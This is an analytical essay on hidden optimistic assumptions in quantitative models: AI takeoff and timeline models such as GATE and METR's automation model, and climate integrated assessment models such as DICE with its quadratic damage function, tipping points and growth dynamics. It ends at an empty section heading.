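# Hidden Optimistic Assumptions in Quantitative Models of AI Risk and Takeoff

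## The models and what it means for an assumption to be hidden

The research organisation Epoch AI describes *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation could change the world economy, as an integrated assessment model (IAM). An IAM joins a physical or technical process to an economy and computes how each affects the other. For decades, climate economists have used the term for models that join global warming to the economy. In GATE, the process is the development of AI.

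Models like this one, and many simpler ones, now supply numbers for the public argument about AI, such as the year when machines will do most AI research or the probability of a catastrophe. Each number depends on choices the modeller made before entering any data, and some of those choices rule out a catastrophe or a sudden change regardless of the data. Economists and climate scientists have long argued about this fault in climate models. The RAND Corporation review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted and researchers checked, calls for AI models to face scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling.

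### Two kinds of climate model

Cost-benefit models put the harm from warming and the cost of preventing it on one scale, money. The best known is DICE, which grew out of the economist William Nordhaus's work in the 1970s. Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024), in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, set out how the 2023 version works. A social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who runs the whole economy, chooses in each period how much to consume, how much to invest and what share $\mu$ of emissions to cut. Of everything the economy produces, the planner can use only the fraction

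$$1 - \Theta(\mu) - \Omega(T)$$

where $\Theta$ is the cost of cutting emissions and $\Omega$ is the damage function, the formula that turns a temperature $T$ into lost output (in DICE, a small multiple of the warming squared). Producing more means emitting more, unless the planner pays to cut, and emissions raise $T$ and so the damage in later periods. The planner picks the path with the highest total welfare, counting later welfare for less. Out of this come an "optimal" amount of warming and the social cost of carbon, which is the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over all future years, discounted to the present. According to Bosetti (2021), in *Integrated Assessment Models for Climate Change*, the users of cost-benefit models have included the British government's Stern Review and the American working group that priced greenhouse gas emissions for federal policy.

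Process-based models hold far more detail about power stations, crops and land, and modellers mostly use them instead to find the cheapest way to stay under a given temperature limit. The modeller sets the limit, or a carbon budget that stands in for it, and the computer searches for the combination of technologies that meets it at the lowest cost. In some of these models every decision takes account of all later ones, so nobody builds a coal plant today if a carbon tax will close it in twenty years. *How 'integrated assessment models' are used to study climate change* (Evans and Hausfather, 2018) defends this "perfect foresight" as a useful way to find an efficient route, although it sounds unrealistic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, draws its emission scenarios from process-based models.

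Most process-based models have no damage function. *What are IAMs*, published by the modellers' own association, the IAM Consortium, explains that with few exceptions these models do not let climate damage feed back into the economy. "A big part of the picture is not being captured," the climate economist Céline Guivarch told Evans and Hausfather. DICE has an explicit term for harm, so people can argue about its size and shape. In a typical process-based model, the place to look for hidden optimism is the list of technologies, because a search for the cheapest route will rely heavily on any cheap future technology the modeller has allowed.

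### Four families of AI model

Compute-based takeoff models begin with effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The modeller estimates how much of it an AI would need to do what people do, and how soon developers will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 based the requirement on estimates of the human brain. Tom Davidson's model of 2023 added a feedback loop in which AI research speeds up as AI takes over parts of it. The output is a set of dates and a takeoff speed, where takeoff is the passage from AI that automates AI research to AI far beyond human ability. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a group of forecasters who also write scenarios, adds a separate measure of "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines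 model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has eight. Sarma and colleagues observe that such models increasingly shape expectations and investment, but also report that nobody had systematically and independently replicated Cotra's model or Davidson's.

Trend extrapolation is much simpler. The forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. METR's best-known series tracks the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about 20 billion dollars a year and growing roughly fourfold annually, and found that it would reach 100 trillion dollars around the end of 2031. Its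 forecasters concede that there is something silly about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but they give the result some weight. The output is usually a date, and forecasters often feed it into a larger model. For instance, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers as ways to set the compute requirement in the AI Futures Model, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough.

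In economic growth models, of which GATE is the fullest example, investment buys computing power and research, which automate tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested. GATE's users set parameters such as the returns to research, the compute needed for full automation and how easily AI labour can replace human labour. The model then projects gross world product, consumption, investment, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI performs over time. As in DICE, a social planner makes the decisions. Epoch AI built GATE for policymakers, economists and AI researchers, and put it online so that they could change the settings themselves.

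Risk estimates are the loosest family, and many of them involve no model of the world. Researchers ask experts or practised forecasters for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by some date, or an analyst splits the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplies the probabilities. The resulting percentage is based on judgement, and people cite it in arguments over how much caution AI deserves. Deliberation does not reliably narrow the range of estimates. Sarma and colleagues relate that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts and forecasters with strong track records still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. Wording also matters a great deal, at least for questions about dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation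 of labour was 2116.

### Where an assumption can hide

A hidden optimistic assumption is a modelling choice that lowers or removes the chance of a bad or abrupt outcome in the output and is not stated alongside the result. "Hidden" does not imply deceit. Epoch AI's paper discusses GATE's limitations for several pages, but a chart of GATE's growth curve pasted into a slide includes none of them. By contrast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) states its condition alongside its forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A reader who expects a slowdown therefore knows to give the forecast less weight.

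Such assumptions sit in four places: parameter values, equations, omissions and the way somebody reports the result.

A parameter value is the easiest kind of hidden assumption to find. One parameter in the AI Futures Model determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing it alone can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Choosing the value that gives the later date makes an abrupt change in the next few years look unlikely. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its values are based on data and the rest are guesses, but anyone who doubts a guess can change it and rerun the model.

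That remedy fails when the assumption lies in an equation. In METR's model the share $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do is

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

Here $C$ is computing power, $S$ is algorithmic efficiency (so $CS$ is effective compute), $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how fast automation spreads. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the model excludes full automation whatever the values of $v$ and $E$. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so their effort goes $1/(1-f)$ times as far: twice as far when AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as far when it does 99 percent. The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding but lets it level off at 105 percent by default, so coding is fully automated at some finite level of capability. METR states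 its own choice openly and calls it conservative. Its median date for 99 percent automation is still 2032, so the ceiling does not make this forecast a slow one.

Omissions are harder to notice because there is no symbol on the page to question. One example is leaving climate damage out of a process-based model. Another is the absence of any catastrophe from both GATE's outputs and its list of limitations, even though the limitations cover data, labour markets, competition between firms and much else.

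Reporting can also mislead, even when the model is sound. In late 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran its model with his own parameters and got a 43 percent chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence within three years. His considered view was 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Someone who quoted only the model's output would have reported a slower takeoff than Lifland expected.

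A model's equations and omissions are both structural assumptions, which no change of parameter values can undo. Modellers usually test their work with a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the parameters one at a time and observe how the result changes. This is worth doing, but it does not test the model's structure. A result may hold under every parameter setting only because an equation allows no other. GATE warns that sensitivity analyses "cannot fully address deeper structural limitations".

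### Two meanings of "optimistic"

People who write about AI forecasts use "optimistic" to mean either that AI will progress fast or that things will turn out well. GATE warns that its neglect of training data could make its timelines "overly optimistic", meaning too early. METR's "conservative" assumptions are likewise conservative about speed. But to someone who worries about losing control of AI, a later date is more comforting, so an assumption that slows progress is the optimistic one. In "hidden optimistic assumption", the word refers to the outcome. The definition includes abrupt change as well as harm because abrupt change leaves less time to prevent or repair harm, even when it causes none itself.

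A model can predict rapid AI progress without modeling whether it turns out well. By the AI Futures Project's reading, GATE reaches human-level AI in 2034 with its median parameters, which is a bold forecast by the standards of most economics. But GATE's outputs give no information about whether people keep control of such AI. Readers may mistake this omission for reassurance, because a consumption curve that climbs to the edge of the chart looks like good news.

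Modelling errors can also make a forecast too alarming. A modeller can build in a fast takeoff as easily as a slow one, and it may be hard to tell at the time which has happened. The AI Futures Project's model of April 2025 put full coding automation in 2027 or 2028. A rebuilt version in December 2025 made the date three to five years later, and the project attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues now expect a harder milestone, the replacement of all human researchers, in 2027. The rebuilt model may well have been better, but it moved the forecast away from the view they now hold.

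An assumption that is reasonable for one purpose can mislead for another. A process-based model that leaves out climate damage can still be used to compare the costs of two routes to 2°C, because the damage is roughly the same on both. But in the same model's scenario without climate policy, the economy grows as though warming did no damage, so treating that scenario as a forecast of prosperity would be seriously misleading. Epoch AI makes a comparable distinction in its guide to GATE, recommending the model for the broad pattern of AI automation and describing its numerical predictions as much less reliable.

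The social planner is a similar case. Bosetti considers it acceptable to treat humanity as a single decision-maker when studying what drives long-run emissions, but finds that studying international climate agreements requires at least one decision-maker per region. GATE uses a planner to avoid arbitrary guesses about how AI markets will work. This simplification is reasonable for a first look at how investment and automation affect each other, but poorly suited to studying whether competition will push companies to release systems early. GATE acknowledges that it cannot show how market concentration affects a firm's decision to withhold a new capability or rush its release.

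## Damage functions that keep climate losses small

Critics of DICE have focused on its damage function. In one of the harshest critiques, *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and colleagues want policymakers to stop using DICE. Keen is an economist, and Lenton is a climate scientist who led the first attempt to catalogue the climate's major tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a system shifts to a different state, often irreversibly.

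### What the formula allows

In the version of DICE that Nordhaus published in 2018, the share of world output lost at a warming of $T$ degrees is

$$D(T) = 0.00227 \times T^2$$

This gives a loss of 2.0 percent at 3°C (0.00227 × 9) and 8.2 percent at 6°C (0.00227 × 36). Nordhaus reported 2.1 and 7.9 percent, and Keen and colleagues quote his coefficient and his percentages without reconciling them. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because a loss proportional to the square of warming quadruples when warming doubles, and 7.9 is less than 3.8 times 2.1. The percentages may come from the formula in earlier versions, which divided output by $1 + aT^2$. With $a$ near 0.00238, that formula gives both of Nordhaus's figures. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

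The loss is relative to what the world would have produced in the same year without climate change, not to today's income. If people in 2100 would otherwise be several times richer than now, an 8 percent loss still leaves them several times richer. The IPCC's 2014 chapter on economic sectors likewise described the estimated damage as "small relative to economic growth".

A quadratic has no threshold because its slope changes at a constant rate. Going from $T$ to $T+1$ degrees costs an extra $a(2T+1)$, so the third degree of warming costs 1.1 percent of output, the fourth 1.6 percent and the sixth 2.5 percent. Each degree costs about 0.45 percentage points more than the one before. Raising $a$ increases all the losses in the same proportion but never produces a jump, so no parameter can represent the belief that an ice sheet or an ocean current will collapse at 2°C. With Nordhaus's coefficient,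 the economy loses all its output at 21°C of warming, and under the older formula it never does.

The missing threshold affects the policy advice. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), which introduced the 2023 version, reports that the policy that best balances costs and benefits lets warming reach 2.6°C in 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that this is well above 2°C because the damage function has no kink there, although the cost of cutting emissions also matters. Forcing the model to keep warming under 2°C raises the social cost of carbon from $50 to $76 a tonne. They interpret a strict limit as equivalent to a damage function that turns sharply upward at 2°C.

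### How Nordhaus set the coefficient

Nobody has observed a world economy at 3°C of warming, so modellers fit damage functions to other researchers' estimates. The IPCC's 2014 report plotted 19 of these, from a gain of 2.3 percent of income at 1°C to a loss of 12.4 percent at 3.2°C. Nordhaus calibrated his function to a subset of them.

Eleven of the 18 studies behind the IPCC's plot followed a method from Nordhaus's 1991 paper, which estimated the harm to each exposed sector and added up the results. He judged that 3 percent of American output came from sectors highly sensitive to climate and 10 percent from moderately sensitive ones. He expected climate change to have a negligible effect on the other 87 percent, which included manufacturing, mining, finance, trade and government. He estimated that the harms he could measure from 3°C of warming would cost a quarter of one percent of national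 income. He raised this to about 1 percent to cover what he had left out, called the adjustment "purely ad hoc", and added a hunch that the true figure was unlikely to exceed 2 percent. At 3°C, the 2018 coefficient gives a loss of almost exactly 2 percent.

Keen and colleagues object that this confuses climate with weather. A roof keeps rain off a production line, but floods and wildfires destroy factories as well as crops, and a factory needs power, materials and workers who can survive outdoors. They cite an estimate that at 5.5°C of warming New York would have 55 days a year of deadly heat and humidity. Nordhaus's original claim was narrower than later uses of it. He wrote only that major *direct* impacts on these sectors were hard to find over the next 50 to 75 years. That was defensible for modest warming, but it doesn't support a curve that runs to 6°C. The IPCC chapter still repeated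 the point about indoor work in 2014 with no such limit.

A second group of studies compared warm and cool places in the present and used the difference in income to predict the effects of warming. The economist Richard Tol, one of the IPCC chapter's two lead authors, pointed out that Alaska and Maryland are about equally rich and inferred that climate is not a primary driver of income. Keen and colleagues answer that Alaska can buy grain from Iowa. If Iowa's harvests fail as well, Alaska's present income is a poor guide to its future income. In their own comparison of American states, temperature explained only about a tenth of the variation in output per person.

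One of the 19 points came from a survey in which Nordhaus questioned 19 people, including himself. Ten were economists, eight of whom worked mainly outside environmental economics. The natural scientists expected about thirty times as much damage as those eight economists. One climate scientist refused to give a number and marvelled that economists would try. For 3°C of warming by 2090, the median estimate was a loss of 1.9 percent and the average was 3.6 percent, which is the only figure from the survey that the IPCC's plot shows.

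Nordhaus lowered the predicted losses with each revision between 2008 and 2018, then raised them in 2023. The losses below are calculated from the coefficients that Keen and colleagues collected and, for 2023, from the 3.1 percent loss that Barrage and Nordhaus give for 3°C of warming.

| Version | Share of output lost | Coefficient $a$ | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $aT^2/(1+aT^2)$ | 0.00284 | 2.5% | 9.3% |
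| 2013 | $aT^2/(1+aT^2)$ | 0.00267 | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| 2017 | $aT^2$ | 0.00236 | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| 2018 | $aT^2$ | 0.00227 | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 2023 | $aT^2$ | 0.00344 | 3.1% | 12.4% |

Barrage and Nordhaus describe the new coefficient as almost twice the one in the 2016 model, but on these figures it is about 1.5 times as large. They also warn against using the function above 4°C, as the last entry in the table does.

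### The dispute over Lenton's survey

In the manual for the 2013 version, Nordhaus acknowledged that his function had no sharp thresholds and called this "consistent with the survey by Lenton et al. (2008)". In *The Climate Casino*, published the same year, he wrote that the survey had found no critical tipping element with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached at least 3°C.

Lenton's survey had warned that "smooth projections of global change" might lull society into a false sense of security. It identified Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet as the greatest threats, with thresholds between 0.5 and 2°C of warming, and said at least five other systems could tip unexpectedly before 2100. The 300 years were its estimate of how long Greenland's ice would take to melt after crossing its threshold, but Nordhaus apparently read them as the time until anything critical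 would happen. He also cited a later table by Lenton that ranked Arctic sea ice as the most likely system to tip and the least harmful. But Lenton had scored the harms only relative to each other and noted that most of them would rank high on an absolute scale.

Keen and colleagues, who include the survey's lead author, are right about what it found. Nordhaus could have made a better argument, that even if Greenland's ice passes its threshold soon, the sea will rise over centuries, and a planner who discounts future welfare will give that rise little weight. But this is a claim about cost, and a modeller can test it only by including tipping points in the model.

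### What tipping points add to the price of carbon

According to Keen and colleagues, including tipping points in DICE can raise the social cost of carbon more than eightfold. The figure seems to come from *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, by Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, which reports a "nearly 8-fold" increase, from 15 to 116 dollars a tonne. They added five tipping points to the 2013 version of DICE: the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, a more persistent El Niño, and a reorganisation of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Each has a hazard rate, the probability per year that it happens if it has not happened yet, which depends on the temperature and on which other systems have already tipped. Each event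 eventually removes between 5 and 15 percent of world output, and all five together remove 38 percent.

The eightfold increase comes from both the tipping points and a change in the social planner's preferences. Cai and colleagues made the planner more averse to risk and more willing to move consumption between periods, which they argue fits financial data better than the preferences in DICE. The new preferences alone raised the price from 15 to 36 dollars, and adding the tipping points then roughly tripled it. The effect of the tipping points under DICE's own preferences is the fairer measure of what DICE had left out. There, they raised the price from 15 to 28 dollars, a little less than double.

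Even the smaller increase is striking, because in the default scenario tipping reduces output in 2100 by only about half a percent on average. Most of the cost comes from the small chance of a large, permanent loss, which a curve of average damages does not show. In the full version, the planner ends carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and holds warming to about 1.4°C in 2100, compared with nearly 3°C in the baseline. Cai and colleagues concede that the size of the final losses is the most debatable part of their model, since almost nobody has estimated it.

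*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) found a much smaller effect. It rebuilt the tipping-point components of earlier economic studies in one model. Eight tipping points together raised the social cost of carbon by 24.5 percent, from 52 to 65 dollars a tonne. Across runs that varied all the uncertain inputs, the average increase was 42.8 percent, and the cost at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs.

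Much of the disagreement is about how much damage each tipping point would do. Cai and colleagues assume that the Atlantic circulation is the most damaging of their five. Dietz and colleagues reproduce a study in which a slower circulation spares some countries harmful warming, so including it lowers the social cost of carbon by 1.4 percent. Keen and colleagues warn that a shutdown would threaten the monsoons of West Africa and India. In Dietz and colleagues' model, the Amazon adds only 0.1 percent, because the model counts only the carbon that dying trees release. Dietz and colleagues call their total a probable underestimate for reasons like this. They repeated that judgement in *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), but added that their critics seemed to have mistaken the extra damage from tipping points for the total damage from climate change.

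### Nordhaus's treatment of catastrophe

Nordhaus included the risk of catastrophe in his earlier work. He assumed that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cost 25 percent of world output, which he later raised to 30 percent, and that its probability was 0.6 percent at 3°C of warming in 2090 and 3.4 percent at 6°C in 2175. These figures imply an average loss of less than 0.2 percent of output at 3°C. But people will pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, and allowing for this raised the cost to about 1 percent of output at 3°C and 7 percent at 6°C. According to Keen and colleagues, this risk made up about half of his total damages at 3°C and most of them at 6°C.

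So a smooth curve can include a catastrophe as a steady loss, like an insurance premium. The premium might be the right size, although the economist Martin Weitzman objected that a fat tail of extreme outcomes can dominate any such average. But in every run of such a model, the world loses a steady 1 percent of its output and never a quarter, so researchers can't use the model to study what would happen after the disaster or how much warning people would have.

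The 2023 version takes the same approach. Barrage and Nordhaus build their 3.1 percent loss at 3°C from three parts: 1.6 percent from a review of published estimates, 1 percent for tipping points, taken from Dietz and colleagues, and 0.5 percent, set by judgement, for losses the other two miss. They assume that all three grow with the square of the warming. The loss from tipping points therefore rises smoothly, from a quarter of a percent at 1.5°C to 1 percent at 3°C, with no threshold at which it jumps.

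Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge most of this. They write that the quadratic form does not reflect concerns about thresholds, and that the studies they reviewed generally omit extreme events, biodiversity loss and social unrest. They still consider a small model the clearest way to study the choice between consuming now and consuming later, and they think the discount rate matters more than the damage estimate. Lowering the discount rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the social cost of carbon from 32 to 485 dollars a tonne. Using a damage estimate about three times as large, 9 percent of output at 3°C, raises it only from 50 to 124 dollars. Both damage estimates are quadratic, so this comparison tests the size of the coefficient but not the shape of the curve.

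The caveats matter more when other researchers borrow the function. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the 2023 damage function to estimate the climate effects of AI. The paper lists the three components and reruns its model with two alternative damage functions. In one of these, 3°C of warming reduces the annual growth of world output by about 0.6 percent. If that means 0.6 percentage points, fifty years at 3°C would leave output about a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. The 2023 function gives a one-off loss of only 3.1 percent, though both functions summarise published research.

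### What 68 climate scientists think

In February 2026 the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, a think tank that presses investors to take climate limits seriously, published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*. The report examines how well economists' damage functions represent the harm that climate scientists expect, and how to improve them. According to Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*, it draws on a survey and workshops with 68 climate scientists from universities, research institutes and government agencies in 12 countries, whose answers were anonymous.

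The scientists largely agreed that the functions underestimate the damage. They thought that local extremes such as floods and heatwaves cause most of the harm but barely show up in the global average temperature that DICE uses. They expected losses to spread between sectors and slow growth itself, and uncertainty to rise sharply as warming approaches and passes 2°C. They also distrusted GDP as a measure, partly because it counts rebuilding after a disaster as output.

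The report's damage functions that draw on the experts' views give losses of 43 to 88 percent at 3 to 4°C, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary in an online library of research on sustainable finance. Even the lowest of these is about fourteen times the 3.1 percent that DICE gives at 3°C. The figures deserve caution because climate scientists can judge whether an ocean current might collapse, but have no special expertise in how trade, migration and investment would respond. Nordhaus's survey had the opposite weakness, since most of his respondents were not climate scientists. Another reason for caution is that Carbon Tracker had criticised DICE in print before the study began. The panel's agreement is good evidence that a smooth curve misrepresents the physical risks, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

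A recent case shows that estimates can be too high as well as too low. "The economic commitment of climate change" (Kotz et al., *Nature*, 2024) projected heavy losses by the middle of the century. The NGFS, a network of central banks and financial supervisors, used it to raise its estimate of damage at 3°C by the end of the century from 7–14 percent of world GDP to around 30 percent. Researchers then found faults in the paper's data. Altiorem gives the corrected mid-century loss as 17 percent, with a range from 6 to 31 percent. The paper has since been withdrawn, which the University of Exeter described as recent by February 2026, so the 30 percent figure is based on a withdrawn paper. The withdrawal does not vindicate the low estimates, because even the bottom of the corrected range is about twice the loss that DICE gives at 3°C.

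### Testing damage functions against past growth

*When Forecasts Meet Reality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), backtests nine published damage functions by comparing what they would have predicted with what happened. It uses IMF growth forecasts to estimate how economies would have grown without further warming, because the forecasters had not systematically allowed for climate change. To check this, the researchers tested whether temperature was related to the forecasts as it is to actual growth, and found that the relationship largely disappeared for forecasts made a year or more ahead.

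They then added each function's predicted climate losses to the forecasts for five overlapping periods between 2011 and 2019 and checked whether this brought them closer to actual income per person. The original forecasts missed by an average of 6.25 percent of starting income. The function that reduced this error most comes from a review of many studies and predicts larger losses than DICE. It cut the error by 0.36 percentage points, or about 6 percent of the total. The 2023 DICE function cut it by 0.06 points.

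IMF forecasters are usually too optimistic about growth, and they already were in the 1970s, before most of the warming. Any function that subtracts something from every country's forecast will therefore tend to improve it. Removing the forecasters' average optimism cut the error by 0.56 points, more than any damage function did, so the improvement from larger damages doesn't show that they fit the record better.

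The test is more informative about the most severe function, by the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, which implies a social cost of carbon above 1,000 dollars a tonne. It increased the average error by 0.25 points. For 2014 to 2019, it predicted large income losses in countries including Canada, Japan and Egypt that are hard to reconcile with their actual growth. But when Emmerling and colleagues considered only the total error after five years, the function improved the forecasts, so part of the problem may be the timing of the losses. They conclude that it probably overstates the short-term effect of warming, and leave open whether it is wrong about the long term.

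Nor can the backtest show whether a threshold lies ahead, because the world warmed by only about 0.2°C during the test, from roughly 0.9 to 1.1°C above pre-industrial levels. Suppose someone adds a second term to Nordhaus's 2018 formula:

$$D(T) = 0.00227\,T^2 + 0.0003\,T^6$$

At 1°C of warming, the extra term reduces output by 0.03 percent, about a two-hundredth of the average forecast error. At 3°C, the formula gives a loss of 24 percent instead of 2 percent, and the loss exceeds total output before warming reaches 4°C. The added coefficient is invented, but no record of growth at around 1°C could distinguish the two curves. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* likewise argues that other functions fit the data as well as the quadratic that central banks use, but give much larger losses.

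The backtest and the scientists' survey therefore conflict less than they seem to. A function can fail the backtest because it exaggerates the effect of a fifth of a degree of warming in the 2010s, and passing doesn't rule out large errors at 3°C. For higher temperatures, Emmerling and colleagues recommend other evidence, such as the climates of the distant past and models that represent physical processes directly. Keen and colleagues report that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse however large the damages, which suggests that its growth model is part of the problem as well as the shape of the damage curve.

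## Growth models that cannot collapse

A damage function gives the output lost to warming in a particular year. The growth model around it determines what the economy does afterwards. DICE uses Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of saving, and GATE uses a later version of it.

### The growth model inside DICE

Before any climate damage, the economy produces

$$Y = A\,K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$$

Here $K$ is capital (buildings and machines), $L$ is the number of workers, and $A$ is productivity, or how much workers produce with a given amount of capital. DICE sets $\gamma$ at 0.3, so doubling capital raises output by about 23 percent.

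Only $K$ responds to events inside the model. A household that stands for the whole population divides each year's output between consumption and saving. Savings become new capital, while old capital wears out. Nordhaus fixed the paths of $L$ and $A$ in advance. Their growth slows over time, but no amount of warming can reduce either, so the model excludes deaths from famine and the loss of technical knowledge.

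The household also never makes a mistake. Keen and colleagues point out that Ramsey's model is unstable because, at any moment, only one level of consumption leads to a steady state. If the household consumes slightly more, it eventually uses up its capital. Modellers deal with this by assuming that after any shock the household jumps at once to the right level, however far away it is. They discard every other path before the calculation begins, including those on which people use up the capital they will need later.

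Climate damage takes a fraction $D$ of output. Suppose that $D$ stays constant and that the economy has settled into steady growth, with capital equal to a fixed multiple $\kappa$ of output. Substituting $K = \kappa Y$ into the production formula and solving for output gives

$$Y = L\,\big[(1-D)A\big]^{1/(1-\gamma)}\,\kappa^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$$

If $D$ is 98 percent, output is about 0.4 percent of what it would have been. It falls by more than the direct loss because a poorer economy accumulates less capital. But output's growth rate depends only on $A$ and $L$, which grow as before. Any constant loss below 100 percent therefore makes the economy smaller without stopping its growth.

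### Losing 98 percent of output

Keen and colleagues tested this by raising the damage coefficient, which Nordhaus set at 0.00236 in the 2017 version of DICE. With his value, losses peak at 3.92 percent of output, when warming reaches 4.08°C. They tried 0.16236 and 0.18236, which are 69 and 77 times as large, and used the optimal carbon price in each run. The experiment tests the growth model and does not estimate climate damage. Nobody thinks these values are realistic. The higher one would remove 18 percent of world output at 1°C of warming, which the world has already passed.

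With the higher coefficient, losses reached 98.46 percent of output at 2.32°C, and consumption per person fell below 400 dollars a year. The economy stagnated for a long time, and then growth resumed at a rate comparable to that in Nordhaus's own scenario. With the lower coefficient, output caught up with that scenario by 2500.

Keen and colleagues then raised the coefficient to 0.19236, and the program failed. It reported an "infeasible solution" and printed a capital stock that fell from 223 trillion dollars in 2015 to 0.07 trillion in 2020. These values do not satisfy the model's equations. A researcher looking for the level of damage that destroys the economy would therefore get an error message. Keen and colleagues suspect that changing the program's numerical tolerance would raise the coefficient at which it fails.

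They conclude that DICE is "incapable of generating economic collapse as a solution". Their own results support a narrower claim. DICE did produce a collapse by any ordinary standard, with people living on a dollar a day, but the collapse did not last because the model keeps the whole population alive and employed, with rising productivity, until capital builds up again. This requires each dollar of capital to yield 20 dollars of output a year at the worst point. In the United States, a dollar of capital yielded about 30 cents in 2019 and has never yielded more than a dollar.

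The planner's response to the damage also affects the outcome. In both runs it ends industrial emissions immediately, at a cost that starts at about 10 percent of the output left after damage. The model also allows negative emissions from 2160, equal to a fifth of what industry would otherwise emit. These negative emissions help less than one might expect. When Keen and colleagues removed them, losses stayed at a constant share of output and the economy recovered later, as the formula above implies.

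The immediate cuts seem much more important. With a coefficient of 0.18236, the damage function reduces output to zero at 2.34°C, and warming peaked at 2.32°C, only about 0.02°C lower. Keen and colleagues did not publish a run with slower cuts, so their experiment cannot separate the growth model's resilience from the planner's perfect response. A few years of delay might well have carried the economy past the limit, where the formula gives negative output and the program has no solution. Their statement that DICE cannot collapse "no matter how extreme the damages are" is therefore too strong, because the model has a breaking point that the planner avoids whenever it can.

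A model can produce a lasting collapse only if warming damages something that accumulates. In a 2015 model by the economists Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern, warming reduces capital and productivity as well as each year's output. Consumption per person fell below the level in standard DICE. Their runs end shortly after 2200, and Keen and colleagues expect that a longer run would also show a recovery, but that is a conjecture. Not every such model need recover. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year, and warming cut that growth by 2 percentage points, output per person would shrink for as long as the warming lasted. Producing this effect in DICE would require a different equation, because no value of its damage coefficient does so.

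### How GATE turns investment into growth

GATE is a loop with four steps. In the first, investment becomes effective compute. The planner can spend on chips, on research into better chips and on research into better algorithms. Effective compute $C$ then changes each year by

$$\dot C = C\,\frac{\dot S}{S} - 0.3\,C + I\,H\,S$$

where $S$ is algorithmic efficiency, $H$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, and $I$ is spending on new chips, net of the extra cost of expanding quickly. The first term is the gain from better algorithms, which improve every chip already installed. The second is the 30 percent of chips that fail or become obsolete each year. The third is the new chips. *GATE* also includes physical limits, such as a cap on computing power based on the heat that computers would release into the environment.

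Effective compute then determines the share of tasks that AI can do. By default, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and full automation requires a training run of $10^{36.5}$ operations, a figure taken from Cotra's report. Between $10^{30.5}$ and $10^{36.5}$ operations, the share is approximately

$$f = 0.1 + 0.15\,(\log_{10} C_T - 30.5)$$

where $C_T$ is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance for what an AI gains by working longer on a problem. Every tenfold increase in $C_T$ therefore automates another 15 percent of all tasks.

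In the third step, automation raises output. GATE divides the computing power assigned to a task by the amount needed to replace one person, and adds the resulting number of "digital workers" to the human ones. Output is

$$Y = A\,X^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

where $X$ combines the labour on all tasks and $A$ is constant. The tasks depend on each other, so those that AI cannot do hold back the rest. With the default settings, if AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of all tasks and the displaced workers did not move to other tasks, $X$ would rise only about 1.9 times.

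Finally, the planner divides the output between consumption, ordinary capital and the three kinds of AI investment, and the loop begins again.

DICE also has a feedback loop, but part of it lowers later output, because more production causes more warming. GATE has no damage function, so it has no equivalent of the coefficient Keen and colleagues raised. In GATE, more capable AI either raises output or leaves it unchanged. The largest training run can only grow, so automation never reverses. The population grows by 0.25 percent a year by default, whatever AI does.

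### What the planner can be wrong about

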